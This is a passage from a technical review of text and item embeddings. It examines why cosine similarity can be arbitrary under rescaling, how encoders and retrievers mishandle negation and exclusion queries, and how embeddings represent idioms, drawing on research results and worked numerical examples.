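Steck and colleagues simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items to test a more realistic case. They used artificial data because they knew of no good measure of semantic similarity for real items. Each item belonged to one of five clusters, and some items were much more popular than others. Each simulated user had random preferences among the clusters and picked items based on those preferences and the items' popularity.

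They then trained 50-dimensional embeddings with both objectives. For the joint penalty, they tried three rescalings that they considered reasonable and plotted the cosines between all pairs of items as heat maps. The three maps differed greatly, although all came from the same model with the same predictions. The separate penalties produced a fourth map.

The researchers compared the maps by eye and did not score how well each one recovered the five clusters. They chose the rescalings themselves, so the simulation shows how much the cosines can change, but not how much they would vary between ordinary training runs.

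### The same freedom in word vectors and neural networks

The problem was already known for word vectors. The training objectives of word2vec and GloVe depend on the vectors only through dot products between word vectors and neighbour vectors. *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings* (Carrington, Bharath and Preston, 2019) points out that you can therefore transform the word vectors by any invertible matrix without changing the objective, as long as you apply the matching inverse transformation to the neighbour vectors. For vectors of 300 numbers, this leaves 45,149 independent ways to change the cosines.

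All these changes preserve constant offsets. If king − man + woman equals queen, the equation still holds after stretching any axis, because every vector is scaled by the same factor along that axis. A linear classifier can also compensate by adjusting its weights. The freedom to rescale the axes undermines cosine similarity, and it can also affect analogy scores because the usual test picks the nearest word by cosine.

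Carrington and colleagues multiplied each dimension of GloVe's published vectors by a random positive number and repeated this 1,000 times. Agreement with human ratings varied widely, but the original vectors scored near the top of the range. This is evidence that training does not settle on an arbitrary scale. When they instead chose the 300 multipliers to fit SimLex-999, the Spearman correlation rose from 0.371 to 0.560. Because they fitted and tested the multipliers on the same 999 word pairs, the gain on new pairs would probably be smaller.

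*Revisiting Skip-Gram Negative Sampling Model With Rectification* (Mu, Yang and Zheng, 2018) remedies this by adding separate penalties to word2vec's objective. Mu and colleagues prove that the only remaining freedom is to rotate or reflect the vectors, which doesn't change their cosines. With vectors of 300 numbers, accuracy on the Google analogy test rose from 67.7% to at most 69.1%. The small gain suggests that the extra freedom had done little to reduce accuracy on that test.

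Neural networks have similar freedom wherever a layer's output goes directly into a linear step. In *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, Cain (2026) applied a matrix to the last hidden layer of a small image classifier and its inverse to the weights that followed. When the matrix stretched some directions 20 times as much as others, about 37% of images got a new nearest neighbour, while every prediction stayed the same. Cain inserted the matrix deliberately and tested only small networks. Larger models contain normalisation layers and other components that may limit this freedom.

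### The reply: train with vectors of length 1

*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) accepts the mathematics but objects to a general warning against cosine. Many text encoders scale every vector to length 1 during training, so their loss depends on the cosines. Stretching an axis changes those cosines and, in general, the loss. On this view, the problem is training with one measure and comparing with another. Cosine is safe only if the training objective rules out changes to the vectors that would alter their cosines.

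Carrington and colleagues had already made much the same argument about word vectors. Steck and colleagues also list training on cosine similarity as one remedy, so the disagreement is narrower than the two titles suggest.

Bouhsine concedes that the warning applies to recommenders trained on dot products, and to deep networks in which several training techniques each affect the scale of the dimensions. Scaling the vectors to length 1 after training doesn't help, because it leaves their cosines unchanged. In the example, (3, 1) and (3, −1) still have a cosine of 0.8, and (1, 3) and (1, −3) still have a cosine of −0.8.

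The reply contains two mistakes. One figure shows two item embeddings under different rescalings and wrongly presents their dot product with each other as unchanged. The dot product of (1, 1) and (1, −1) is 0, but when they are rescaled to (3, 1) and (3, −1), it is 8. Only the dot products between users and items stay the same, because the user embeddings are rescaled inversely.

The other mistake is in the proof that no rescaling can keep every item at length 1. Take the items (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), which have a cosine of 0. Multiplying the first axis by √1.5 and the second by √0.5 gives (0.87, 0.5) and (0.87, −0.5). Both still have length 1, but their cosine is now 0.5. This exception works only because the two items have the same squared coordinates. Each item's length gives one equation for the unknown scale factors, so a large and varied set of items would normally rule out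 any rescaling. The argument therefore holds for typical data, but Bouhsine states it for every set of embeddings.

### A unique cosine can still be wrong

Fixing the scale leaves only one possible cosine for each pair under the training objective, but that value isn't necessarily a correct measure of meaning. Steck and colleagues leave open whether the unique solution from the separate penalties gives the best similarities.

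Cain suggests whitening as a standard choice of coordinates because it gives the same cosines whichever rescaling one starts from. But if there are as many dimensions as items, whitening without first subtracting the average makes all the items perpendicular. The cosine between any two different items is then 0, so the cosines are unique but don't show which items are similar.

Another remedy from Steck and colleagues is to apply cosine to the model's predictions instead of its embeddings. The two items in the example have predicted scores of (9, 3) and (3, 9), which have a cosine of 0.6 in every layout. The separate penalties gave 0.33. Both values are unique, but the algebra doesn't determine which is closer to the items' real similarity.

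*Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process* (Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) gives conditions under which contrastive training produces correct cosines. It assumes that hidden factors generate the data and form a vector of length 1. If these vectors are spread evenly over all directions, and the two members of a matching pair are equally likely to differ in any direction, an ideal encoder recovers the factors up to a rotation, so the cosine between two embeddings equals the cosine between their true factors. The proof also requires an unlimited number of non-matching examples.

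The two items in a real training pair are unlikely to differ equally in every respect. In *InfoNCE*, Rusak, Reizinger and colleagues (2024) simulated data with ten factors, five of which varied more within matching pairs than the other five. Standard contrastive training with vectors of length 1 recovered the stable factors but almost nothing of the more variable ones. Two items that differed only in the more variable factors would therefore have a cosine near 1.

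Rusak and colleagues designed a loss that recovers both groups in simulations. On CIFAR-10, a set of photographs, the loss kept more information about properties such as brightness, but object-recognition accuracy fell from 90.9% to 88.4%. These experiments used images and artificial data. If text encoders behave the same way, training on pairs that share a topic but differ in tone would tend to remove tone from the embeddings.

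### Which systems are exposed

The rescaling problem is clearest when a recommender is trained on dot products and its developers then use cosine to find similar items. Feng and Watanabe (2026) note in *When Does Embedding Magnitude Matter?* that LightGCN, a widely used recommender, trains on dot products, while SimpleX, another recommender, trains on cosine. The text encoders BGE and E5 also train on cosine, as does CLIP, which matches images with captions. Their cosines do not have the rescaling problem, although E5's still cluster near the top of the scale and need calibration.

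DPR, an early dense retriever, trains on dot products and has separate encoders for questions and passages, so one encoder can stretch an axis while the other shrinks it, without changing the dot product. If a model uses the same encoder for both, stretching an axis would affect both vectors and change their dot product, so its angles are not arbitrary in the same way. But cosine still discards vector lengths that the model learned to use.

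Only some models in Sentence Transformers, a popular software library, are safe, although Bouhsine counts the library among the safe systems. Its *Pretrained Models* lists search models that produce vectors of length 1 alongside others tuned for the dot product, such as multi-qa-mpnet-base-dot-v1. According to the library's *MSMARCO Models*, the dot-product models produce embeddings of different lengths, and users must compare them with the dot product.

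Ignoring that advice can make search results worse. Feng and Watanabe trained a search model called Contriever with a score that took the length of each passage's vector into account. Ranking the passages by cosine instead lowered its search quality from 33.4 to 27.3 on a 100-point scale. On the STS Benchmark, however, Contriever did about equally well with cosine (Spearman correlation 0.788) and the dot product (0.784).

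Training on cosine from the start also has a drawback, because the model can no longer use vector length. Feng and Watanabe trained LightGCN on a set of film ratings, and it scored 5.35 out of 100 for ranking quality with dot products and 4.61 with cosine. The gap depended on how sharply the loss penalized near misses, and at the mildest setting cosine did about as well.

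## Negation: texts that say the opposite and score as similar

Adding "not" to a sentence can reverse its claim while leaving its topic and nearly all its words unchanged. Text encoders often place the negated sentence closer to the original than they place a paraphrase, even when their training determines the angles between vectors. Search systems that compare one vector per text therefore do badly when the answer depends on a negation, and systems that process the query and the document together usually do better.

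### Hot and cold

Static word vectors already have this problem with antonyms, which are words with opposite meanings. "Hot" and "cold" both describe water, weather and drinks, so they share most of their neighbours. Suppose a small corpus gives these counts:

| | water | weather | drink | summer | winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hot | 6 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| cold | 6 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| scalding | 6 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

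The cosine between "hot" and "cold" is 94/103, or 0.91. The cosine between "hot" and "scalding", which mean nearly the same thing, is only 0.75, because people rarely call the weather scalding. The counts for "summer" and "winter" differ between "hot" and "cold", but they have little effect on the cosine. Word2vec and GloVe compress statistics of this kind, so their vectors have the same weakness.

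Stretching embeddings along a single direction would not separate antonyms in general, because hot and cold differ in temperature, while clean and dirty differ in cleanliness. This helps explain why offsets between opposites vary so much in BATS.

Counter-fitting, a method that Nikola Mrkšić and colleagues published in 2016, uses lists of antonyms and synonyms instead. It adjusts trained vectors to reduce three penalties. The first pushes listed antonyms apart until their cosine is 0 or less, the second pulls listed synonyms together, and the third keeps words near their original neighbours. For "hot" and "cold" in the example, the first penalty would start at 0.91. The method is limited by its lists, since no list could cover every pair of contradictory sentences.

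### One added word

*Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (Kersting, Castelli and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from SONAR, a multilingual sentence encoder. A 44-word sentence from US government regulations says that additional funding "may be available" for certain grants. Changing this to "may very well be available" gives a cosine of 0.96 with the original sentence. Changing it to "may not be available" gives a higher cosine, 0.98.

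The example is not clear-cut. The two sentences do not strictly contradict each other, because funding that may be available also may not be. The paraphrase also adds two words, while the negation adds only one.

*Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) uses nine encoders to compare the headline "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a paraphrase and with its negation. Eight encoders gave the negation a higher cosine similarity than the paraphrase, and the ninth gave both 0.95. One version of GTE gave the negation 0.94 and the paraphrase 0.82.

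Cao then used a program to negate the first sentence of each training pair in the STS Benchmark. When people had rated the original pair's similarity between 0.8 and 1 (rescaled to 0–1), the first sentence was closer to its partner than to its negation in 77% of cases. For pairs rated between 0.6 and 0.8, it was closer to its negation in 52% of cases. The encoders thus score a negated sentence about as highly as a rough paraphrase that gets some important information wrong. Calibration cannot correct this error because the negation ranks above many paraphrases.

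### Ranking two documents for two queries

A high cosine between opposites doesn't necessarily harm a search engine, because the engine only has to rank the right document first. *NevIR* (Weller, Lawrie and Van Durme, 2023) tested this with 2,556 pairs of documents that differ in a negation. In one pair, both documents describe how steel replaced nickel in coins, but the first excludes the United States and Canada while the second includes them.

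Crowd workers wrote one query for each of two documents, such as "What countries did not replace nickel with iron alloys in the 20th century?" and the same question without "not". They could not use words that appeared in only one of the documents, so that matching words would not reveal the answer. A system gets a point only if it ranks the right document first for both queries. Guessing scores 25%, and choosing the same document for both queries scores 0. Three people each tried ten examples and made no mistakes.

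A little algebra shows why an encoder can score below chance. Let δ be the difference between the two document vectors, m the average of the two query vectors, and p half the difference between the query vectors. The encoder gets the point only if

p·δ > |m·δ|

The vector m represents what the queries have in common, mainly their topic. If the topic favours one document even slightly more than the negation favours the other, the same document ranks first for both queries. Weller and colleagues found that this was the usual error and that the two documents had nearly identical vectors.

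van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducing NevIR*, repeated the test and added newer systems. The table gives the best score of each type.

| Type of system | What it compares | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word matching (TF-IDF) | Shared words, with rare words counting more | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Single-vector retriever | One vector per text | 11.1% | 39.0% |
| Late interaction (ColBERT) | One vector per token | 19.7% | 19.8% |
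| Cross-encoder | Both texts, read together by one network | 50.6% | 65.2% |
| Language model as reranker | The query and both documents in one prompt | not tested | 77.3% |

GritLM, a 7-billion-parameter model trained both to embed text and to generate it, has the highest score of any single-vector system. The next-best, from OpenAI, scored 22.6%. Another retriever built on the same language model as GritLM scored 19.7%, so GritLM's size and base model do not explain its lead.

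Models that read both texts together can also score poorly. One cross-encoder scored 24.9%, and a small language model used as a reranker scored 11.4%. Training data seems to matter, since cross-encoders trained to recognise contradictions generally score higher than similar ones trained on web searches, which contain little negation. The top score comes from o3-mini, a model from early 2025, so current language models probably do better.

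A cross-encoder can compare "not" in the query with the relevant phrase in the document, but it has to process every document again for each new query. Search engines therefore usually retrieve candidates with stored vectors and use a cross-encoder to rerank only the best ones. The cross-encoder can reorder two documents that say opposite things, but it cannot recover a document that the vector search missed.

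### Queries that exclude something

In NevIR, the negation is mainly in the documents. *ExcluIR* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studies queries that name something the user does not want, such as a request for science-fiction films of 2019 other than *Avengers: Endgame*. ChatGPT wrote queries for pairs of related documents, and 17 workers checked and corrected the 3,452 queries in the test. A system succeeds if it ranks the wanted document above the excluded one, so guessing scores 50%.

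BM25, a standard word-matching formula, reached 53.5%, because naming the unwanted film raises the score of the page about it. Zhang and colleagues also trained several systems on ordinary questions, with and without 70,293 exclusion queries.

| System | Type | Ordinary questions | With exclusion queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPR | One vector per text | 58.8% | 61.0% |
| Sentence-T5 | One vector per text | 67.8% | 68.0% |
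| ColBERT | One vector per token | 60.0% | 59.7% |
| NCI | Generates a document's code | 56.8% | 73.0% |
| SEAL | Generates phrases from a document | 60.0% | 78.0% |

The two generative systems gained the most. They produce an identifier piece by piece and can attend to every word of the query at each step. ColBERT matches each query token with its most similar document token and adds up the scores. A name after "besides" therefore still raises the score of a document that contains it, and "besides" itself has no counterpart in the document.

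These scores also depend on the ordinary training data. When Zhang and colleagues trained Sentence-T5 on HotpotQA instead, it scored only 55.4%. They attribute the difference to HotpotQA's less varied questions. Another likely cause is that HotpotQA marks two documents as relevant to each question, and ExcluIR takes its document pairs from HotpotQA. Training on HotpotQA therefore rewards a system for retrieving both documents in a pair, including the one an exclusion query rules out.

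### Contradictory evidence in a larger collection

In *Coverage Under Contradiction*, Abrishamchian, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested negation in whole document collections. They started from six datasets that list the claims a complete set of search results should support. A language model negated each claim and rewrote supporting documents to match, producing 63,372 pairs of original and edited documents. They then added the edited documents to the collections and required a complete set of results to support both versions of each claim.

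They scored the top 20 results with a measure that halves the credit each time another document repeats a claim. BM25 lost 16.8% of its original score, while two dense retrievers, Qwen3 and Jina, lost 22.3% and 24.5%. The losses were nearly equal on a simpler measure, the share of claims supported by at least one of the top 20 results, at 21.4% for BM25, 22.9% for Qwen3 and 23.6% for Jina.

The larger drop on the first measure shows that the dense retrievers lost more of their ability to return varied evidence. But some loss would occur even if negation caused no trouble, because the same 20 places must now cover nearly twice as many claims.

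BM25 also scored the original document higher than its edited version in 84% of the pairs with the smallest edits, compared with 58% for Qwen3 and 56% for Jina. Abrishamchian and colleagues conclude that BM25 distinguishes the two better. However, BM25 uses only word counts and document length, so it cannot detect a contradiction. An edit lowers the document's score if it deletes a query word or makes the document longer. The queries are about a topic, not one side of a dispute, so scoring both documents equally is not necessarily a mistake.

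The edits also did not always work. Two people checked 120 pairs, and one judged that the edited document had stopped supporting the original claim in 58% of cases, while the other judged that it had in 88%.

### Is the information missing?

In *Similarity Is Not Logic* (July 2026), Alshehri, Yang and colleagues examined whether CLIP, the encoder for images and captions, leaves negation out of its vectors or gives it too little weight in its scores. They subtracted the vector for an object, such as "dog", from the vector for its negation, "not dog", and compared these differences across objects. The average cosine between the differences was 0.62, so "not" shifts the vector in a fairly consistent direction.

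When images are projected onto this "not" direction alone, an image without the object gets a higher value than an image with it in 70% of cases. But the full caption "no dog" also contains "dog", which affects the score more. With full captions, images without the named object outscored images with it in only 11.2% of comparisons. The rankings for captions such as "a dog" and "no dog" were nearly the same, with an average Spearman correlation of 0.94 across objects.

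This is because both effects are small. On average, adding the "not" offset lowers the score by 0.017 for images that contain the object and raises it by 0.008 for images that don't. Suppose a picture of a dog has a cosine of 0.26 with "dog" and a picture of an empty street has 0.20. Adding the offset changes these scores to 0.243 and 0.208, so the dog picture still scores higher.

Amplifying the part of the caption vector that does not come from the object's name raised accuracy on negated captions from 12% to about 66%. The vector therefore already contained information about the negation, but that information had too little influence. The effect also depended on the wording. Used alone, this part of the vector ranked images correctly 65% of the time for "not a dog" but only 53% for "no dog", barely better than chance. Amplifying it cannot help with "neither a dog nor a cat", where it scored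 about 18%, worse than chance, because it favoured images in which both named objects were prominent.

Matching captions to images is a harder test than comparing two texts in one respect, because a photograph has no visible "not" to match. The evidence for text encoders is less direct. SONAR has a decoder that turns vectors back into sentences. Kersting and colleagues gave it the vectors of two restaurant reviews, one describing terrible food and slow service and the other describing excellent food and prompt service. The decoder reproduced both almost word for word, so the vectors must contain the reviewers' opinions. Given the midpoint between the two vectors, it produced a review with excellent food and slow service.

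### Training on negated sentences

Standard training data does little to make an encoder emphasise negation. Petcu, Bhargav and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Negation for NLP and Neural Retrievers*, point out that contrastive training separates texts with different content, but a statement and its negation have nearly the same content. An obvious remedy is to include negated sentences among the texts that training pushes apart.

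*Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (Truong, Verspoor and colleagues, 2025) did this with about 31,000 sentences. GPT-3.5 negated each one in four ways: by negating the verb, with a word such as "no" or "never", with a prefix or suffix such as "un-", and by substituting an antonym or a negative word. It also wrote two hedged versions of each, with words such as "probably". Training moved each sentence's embedding closer to those of its hedged versions and further from those of its negated ones. The table shows the effect on all-mpnet, including its results on MTEB, a collection of 56 general tests for text encoders.

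| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| NevIR | 8.1 | 40.6 |
| ExcluIR | 69.3 | 73.1 |
| MTEB classification | 65.1 | 69.7 |
| MTEB sentence similarity | 80.3 | 77.5 |
| MTEB retrieval | 43.1 | 35.8 |
| MTEB average | 58.8 | 57.1 |

The cosine between "Global warming is real" and "Global warming is a hoax" fell from 0.81 to 0.39. Truong and colleagues describe general performance as competitive, and the average score fell by less than two points. But the score on ordinary retrieval fell by about a sixth, which is a large loss for a search engine.

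Training directly on NevIR has a similar drawback, because it makes ordinary search worse. van den Elsen and colleagues raised a single-vector model, multi-qa-mpnet, from 11.1% to 50.1% on NevIR. They also tested it on MS MARCO, a set of real web searches. Each search scores 1 if the first relevant passage is at the top, 1/2 if it is second, and so on. When they stopped training at the best NevIR result, the model scored only 0.06 on MS MARCO. Stopping at the best average of the two tests gave 0.20 on MS MARCO and 48.9% on NevIR, but that model had still lost some of its ordinary search quality.

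The training also transferred poorly. Of the four systems that van den Elsen and colleagues trained, only a cross-encoder improved on ExcluIR after training on NevIR, or on NevIR after training on ExcluIR. The two tests use different forms of negation. Petcu and colleagues distinguish "not" and "no" from exclusions such as "besides", prefixes and suffixes such as "un-" and "-less", verbs with a negative meaning such as "refuse", and pairs of antonyms. An encoder that learns to react to one form may not react to the others, let alone to a reversal of meaning that no word signals.

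### Reweighting the dimensions

Cao's alternative leaves the encoder unchanged and multiplies each dimension of its output by a weight. The method needs examples that each consist of a text, a paraphrase and a negation. For each dimension's term in the cosine, Cao subtracts the negation's value from the paraphrase's and averages over the examples. If the result for dimension k is vₖ, after dividing by the largest such value, its weight is proportional to

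exp(a vₖ)

where a sets how strongly the weights favour negation. As an invented example, let the three numbers in each vector stand for topic, wording and negation:

| | Vector | Cosine with the text | After reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | (8, 2, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Paraphrase | (8, −2, 1) | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Negation | (8, 2, −1) | 0.97 | 0.79 |

The values of v are 0 for topic, −4 for wording and 1 for negation. With a set to 1, the weights are in the ratio 1 to 0.02 to 2.72, which almost removes wording and magnifies negation. The text is now closer to its paraphrase than to its negation.

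Cao reports significant improvements on both simple and complex tests of negation. Performance on other tasks doesn't change, because they still use the original vectors, but a developer has to know in advance which comparisons depend on negation. Weighting individual dimensions also works best when some dimensions carry more information about negation than others, and it cannot isolate a direction that is spread evenly across all dimensions.

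### What one dot product can express

Zhang and colleagues argue that a single query vector is a bottleneck when two documents are similar, because it must be close to one and far from the other. A query vector can favor the wanted document whenever the two document vectors differ, but widening its lead means matching that document less closely. Suppose both document vectors have length 1 and a cosine of 0.98 with each other. A query vector identical to the wanted document's scores 1 with that document and 0.98 with the one that says the opposite, a lead of only 0.02. The largest possible lead is 0.2, from a query vector that points along the difference between the document vectors. That query scores only 0.1 with the wanted document and −0.1 with the other, so pages on different topics could easily score higher than both.

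Suppose a document's vector has two numbers, one for how much it concerns dogs and one for how much it concerns cats. The query "dogs but not cats" is then (1, −1). It gives a page about dogs alone (1, 0) a score of 1 and a page about both (1, 1) a score of 0, as it should. But a long page mostly about dogs, with a section on cats, might have the vector (3, 1) and score 2, higher than the page about dogs alone.

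Changing the query to (1, −3) lowers the long page's score to 0, but it also magnifies small errors in a page's cat value. Dogs and cats share many contexts, so an encoder may give a page about dogs alone the vector (1, 0.4). That page now scores −0.2, below a page about neither animal. A single dot product can weigh the two topics against each other, but no query vector can make it disqualify a page for any amount of cat content.

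In practice, encoders give the excluded topic a positive weight rather than a negative one. Alshehri and colleagues expressed CLIP's vectors for captions of the form "A but not B" as a mixture of A and B. About 59% of the weight fell on A and 41% on B, both positive.

Dot-product search cannot satisfy some requests if each document vector is the sum of its topics. For "dogs or cats, but not both", the pages about one animal should score higher than the page about both and the page about neither. With one dimension per animal, the wanted pages are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the unwanted pages are (1, 1) and (0, 0). Each pair adds up to (1, 1), so the two pairs have the same total score for any query, and the wanted pages cannot both outscore the unwanted ones. An extra dimension for "both" would solve the problem, which raises the question of how many dimensions an encoder needs.

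*On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (2025) proves a lower bound on the number of dimensions that embeddings need to rank every relevant document above every irrelevant one. The bound uses a table with a row for each query and a column for each document, containing +1 where the document is relevant and −1 where it is not. The table's sign rank is the smallest rank of any table of numbers with the same signs. If vectors with d dimensions rank the documents correctly for every query, subtracting a suitable cut-off from each row of scores gives a table with those signs and a rank of at most d + 1. So d must be at least the sign rank minus 1, however good the training is.

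The bound limits how many different combinations of documents a set of queries can pick out, and it is not specific to negation. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-based Link Prediction* (2025) applies related mathematics to databases of facts and shows that if no query has more than c right answers, 2c + 1 dimensions are enough for a database of any size. Reversing every sign in the table does not change its sign rank, so queries that each exclude at most c documents and accept all the others need no more dimensions than that. Both results concern whether suitable vectors exist, and training may still fail to find them. So the low scores on NevIR, where each query only has to order two documents, do not follow from the bound.

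Another approach uses more than one dot product. Alshehri and colleagues use a language model to split a caption into its concepts. They then score each concept separately with CLIP and turn each score into a probability p that the concept is present. For a concept the caption excludes, they use 1 − p. They combine these values so that the weakest condition counts most, and use the result to correct CLIP's original score.

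On a test in which CLIP chooses between two captions for an image, the method raised accuracy on "A but not B" captions from 66.0% to 82.8%, with chance at 50%. Ordinary image search hardly changed, at 55.2% compared with 55.3%. The method still depends on how well CLIP detects the objects named in the captions. Across all caption types, accuracy was 90.4% when CLIP detected every named object well and 76.0% when it detected at least one poorly.

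## Idioms: phrases whose meaning is not in their words

Replacing an idiom with a plain paraphrase changes the words but keeps the meaning, unlike adding a negation. "Grey matter" and "brain" mean the same thing but share no words, and many models place "grey matter" closer to "silvery material" than to "brain". The vectors sometimes do contain the idiomatic meaning, but whether researchers find it depends on which vectors they compare.

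### Adding up the words

A phrase is compositional if its meaning follows from its words and how they combine. "Research project" is compositional, while "gravy train", which means an easy way of making money, is not. Many phrases are partly compositional, such as "grandfather clock", which is a clock but has little to do with grandfathers.

The simplest vector for a phrase is the sum of its word vectors, or their average, which points in the same direction. To check it, one can treat the phrase as a single word and train a vector for it from its own neighbours. In this invented example, the numbers stand for contexts about food, railways, money and science:

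| | gravy train | research project |
|---|---|---|
| First word | (3, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 3) |
| Second word | (0, 3, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 2, 2) |
| Sum of the words | (3, 3, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 2, 5) |
| Phrase as a single word | (1, 0, 4, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 3) |
| Cosine of the last two | 0.17 | 0.998 |

No weighted sum of the vectors for "gravy" and "train" can produce the third number in the phrase's vector, because neither word occurs in texts about money. Tayyar Madabushi, Gow-Smith and colleagues note in *SemEval-2022 Task 2* (2022) that researchers have used the gap between the sum and the phrase's own vector to estimate how idiomatic a phrase is. The method works only for phrases common in the training text, and it gives "gold mine" the same vector whether the speaker means a mine or a profitable business.

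A transformer can in principle do better, because attention lets the vector for "train" take in information from "gravy" and the rest of the sentence.

### Brain or silvery material

He, Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Idiomaticity in Word Representations*, tested this with 280 English and 180 Portuguese two-word compounds. Their dataset has 32,200 sentences, with each compound appearing in three natural sentences and in short neutral ones such as "This is an eager beaver". People rated the compounds in the natural sentences from 0 (idiomatic) to 5 (compositional), with about ten ratings per sentence. The English compounds that the researchers had classed as idiomatic averaged 0.95, and the compositional ones averaged 4.13.

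The researchers then replaced each compound in four ways and worked out how a good model should respond.

| Replacement | Example | Cosine with the original should be |
|---|---|---|
| True synonym | grey matter → brain | high for every compound |
| Synonym of each word | grey matter → silvery material | high only for compositional compounds |
| One of the two words | crocodile tears → tears | high only if that word keeps the meaning |
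| Random words of similar frequency | police car → supermarket city | low for every compound |

Comparing whole sentences was almost useless because nearly all the cosines were high, even with random replacements. The natural English sentences average 23 words, and the two versions share over 91% of them. He and colleagues therefore also compared only the compound and its replacement, averaging the contextual embeddings of each one's tokens within the sentence.

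The cosine with the true synonym should not depend on how compositional a compound is, so its correlation with the human ratings should be about 0. The cosine with the word-for-word synonyms should rise with the ratings. The models came close to the opposite pattern. These are the Spearman correlations for English natural sentences, with a dash where the result was not statistically significant:

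| Model | True synonym | Synonym of each word |
|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 0.62 | – |
| GloVe | 0.62 | 0.18 |
| BERT | 0.39 | −0.40 |
| Multilingual BERT | 0.67 | 0.21 |
| Llama 2 (13 billion parameters) | 0.36 | 0.29 |

The difference in the first column remained when He and colleagues removed compounds whose synonym repeats one of their words: the models still preferred the true synonym less often for idioms than for compositional compounds. Such repetition could have explained the difference, because it raises the cosine and is common among compositional compounds, as with "research lab" and "research facility". Adjusting the few dimensions that dominate cosine in these models also changed little.

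They measured this preference, which they call affinity, as the cosine with the true synonym minus the cosine with the word-for-word synonym. Affinity should be clearly positive for idioms and near 0 for compositional compounds, where both replacements are acceptable. In every model, average affinity was near 0, and idioms had the lowest values. In BERT, the idiom with the highest affinity, "box office", ranked only 53rd among the English compounds, and "grey matter" ranked last.

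Two of the paper's examples show how much the models differ. "Random" is the average for replacements with random words.

| | brain | silvery material | random | hard worker | restless rodent | random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original compound | grey matter | grey matter | grey matter | eager beaver | eager beaver | eager beaver |
| word2vec | 0.27 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| BERT | 0.68 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
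| Llama 2 | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

BERT gives random words a higher cosine similarity than the right answer, but Llama 2 gets both idioms right. Llama 2's average affinity supports the conclusion of He and colleagues that static and contextual models fail to a similar degree. But its correlation between affinity and compositionality was only 0.17, compared with 0.51 to 0.58 in the other models, so its bias against idioms was much weaker.

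### Guinea pigs and test subjects

Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues had earlier organised a public competition on idioms in English, Portuguese and Galician, with 8,683 examples. One part tested whether systems represent an idiom consistently. It took a sentence about someone afraid of becoming a guinea pig and replaced the idiom with "test subject", which is correct, or "pig", which is not. If each phrase stands for the sentence that contains it, a good encoder should satisfy

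cos(guinea pig, test subject) = 1

cos(guinea pig, pig) = cos(test subject, pig)

An encoder that still represents "guinea pig" as an animal fails the second condition, because it places "guinea pig" closer to "pig" than it places "test subject." An encoder that gave every text the same vector would satisfy both conditions, so it helps that the test also includes ordinary sentence pairs with human ratings.

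Without training on idiom similarity, the two leading systems had Spearman correlations of 0.40 and 0.43 with the required scores on the idiom examples, but 0.86 and 0.89 with the ratings of ordinary pairs. Even systems trained on idiom examples reached only 0.43 on idioms.

The organisers' baseline gave each idiom its own token with a random vector, so that "guinea pig" no longer contained "pig". The baseline scored 0.23. Phelps (2022, *drsphelps at SemEval-2022 Task 2*) replaced the random vectors with ones that the BERTRAM method derives from a few example sentences. This raised the score to 0.40 and won the part of the contest without idiom training. A random token also discards whatever BERT had learned about "guinea" followed by "pig", so the gain does not prove that BERT lacked the idiomatic meanings.

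In the other part of the competition, systems only had to decide whether a phrase was idiomatic in a given sentence, and they did much better. The best F1 score (which combines precision and recall and is at most 1) was 0.89 on phrases absent from the training data, and 0.94 when systems were given one idiomatic and one literal example of each phrase, where available. The winner in the second setting simply put markers around the phrase before training the network. But a system can learn that "guinea pig" isn't literal without learning that it means "test subject".

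### Does the phrase fit its context?

Static word vectors are enough to detect many idiomatic uses. *Geometry of Compositionality* (Gong, Bhat and Viswanath, 2016) starts from the observation that a literal phrase usually has related words around it. The words near "cutting edge" include "sharp" and "tool" when the phrase is literal, and "technology" and "competitive" when it is idiomatic.

Their method takes the vectors of the 10 to 20 content words in the context and uses principal component analysis to find about three directions that capture most of their variation. These directions span a subspace. If p is the phrase's vector and Pp its projection onto that subspace, the score is

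cos(p, Pp) = |Pp| / |p|

A score near 1 means the phrase's vector lies almost entirely within the subspace of its context, so the phrase is probably literal. Suppose the dimensions are tools, sharpness, technology and film, and "cutting edge" has the vector (2, 2, 1, 0), with length 3. If the context spans tools and sharpness, the projection is (2, 2, 0, 0), and the score is 2.83/3 = 0.94. If the context spans technology and film, the projection is (0, 0, 1, 0), and the score is 1/3 = 0.33. A threshold tuned on training examples separates literal from idiomatic uses.

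Gong and colleagues tested this on 104 English and 64 Chinese phrases, in literal and idiomatic contexts. With word2vec vectors, the subspace method was right in 85.6% of the English cases and 81.3% of the Chinese ones. Averaging the context vectors and taking the cosine with the phrase's vector was right in 80.3% and 78.1%. So most of the accuracy comes from comparing the phrase with its context, and the subspace method adds three to five percentage points.

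The method can also classify each word in a phrase separately as literal or idiomatic. In "spelling bee", for example, only "bee" is idiomatic. On 90 English compounds, its F1 score was 84.2% for the first word and 73.4% for the second. A method that used Wiktionary entries got 75.5% and 74.7%.

The same score classified uses of six words in tweets, such as "nice" and "love", as sarcastic or not with 61% to 79% accuracy. On Reddit comments, it slightly beat a system with 50,000 word features (an F1 score of 0.43 compared with 0.38), but it labeled about three and a half times as many comments ironic as actually were.

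In all these tests, a low score indicates only that the literal meaning doesn't fit. It cannot tell us that "cutting edge" means "advanced".

### "A piece of cake" inside a language model

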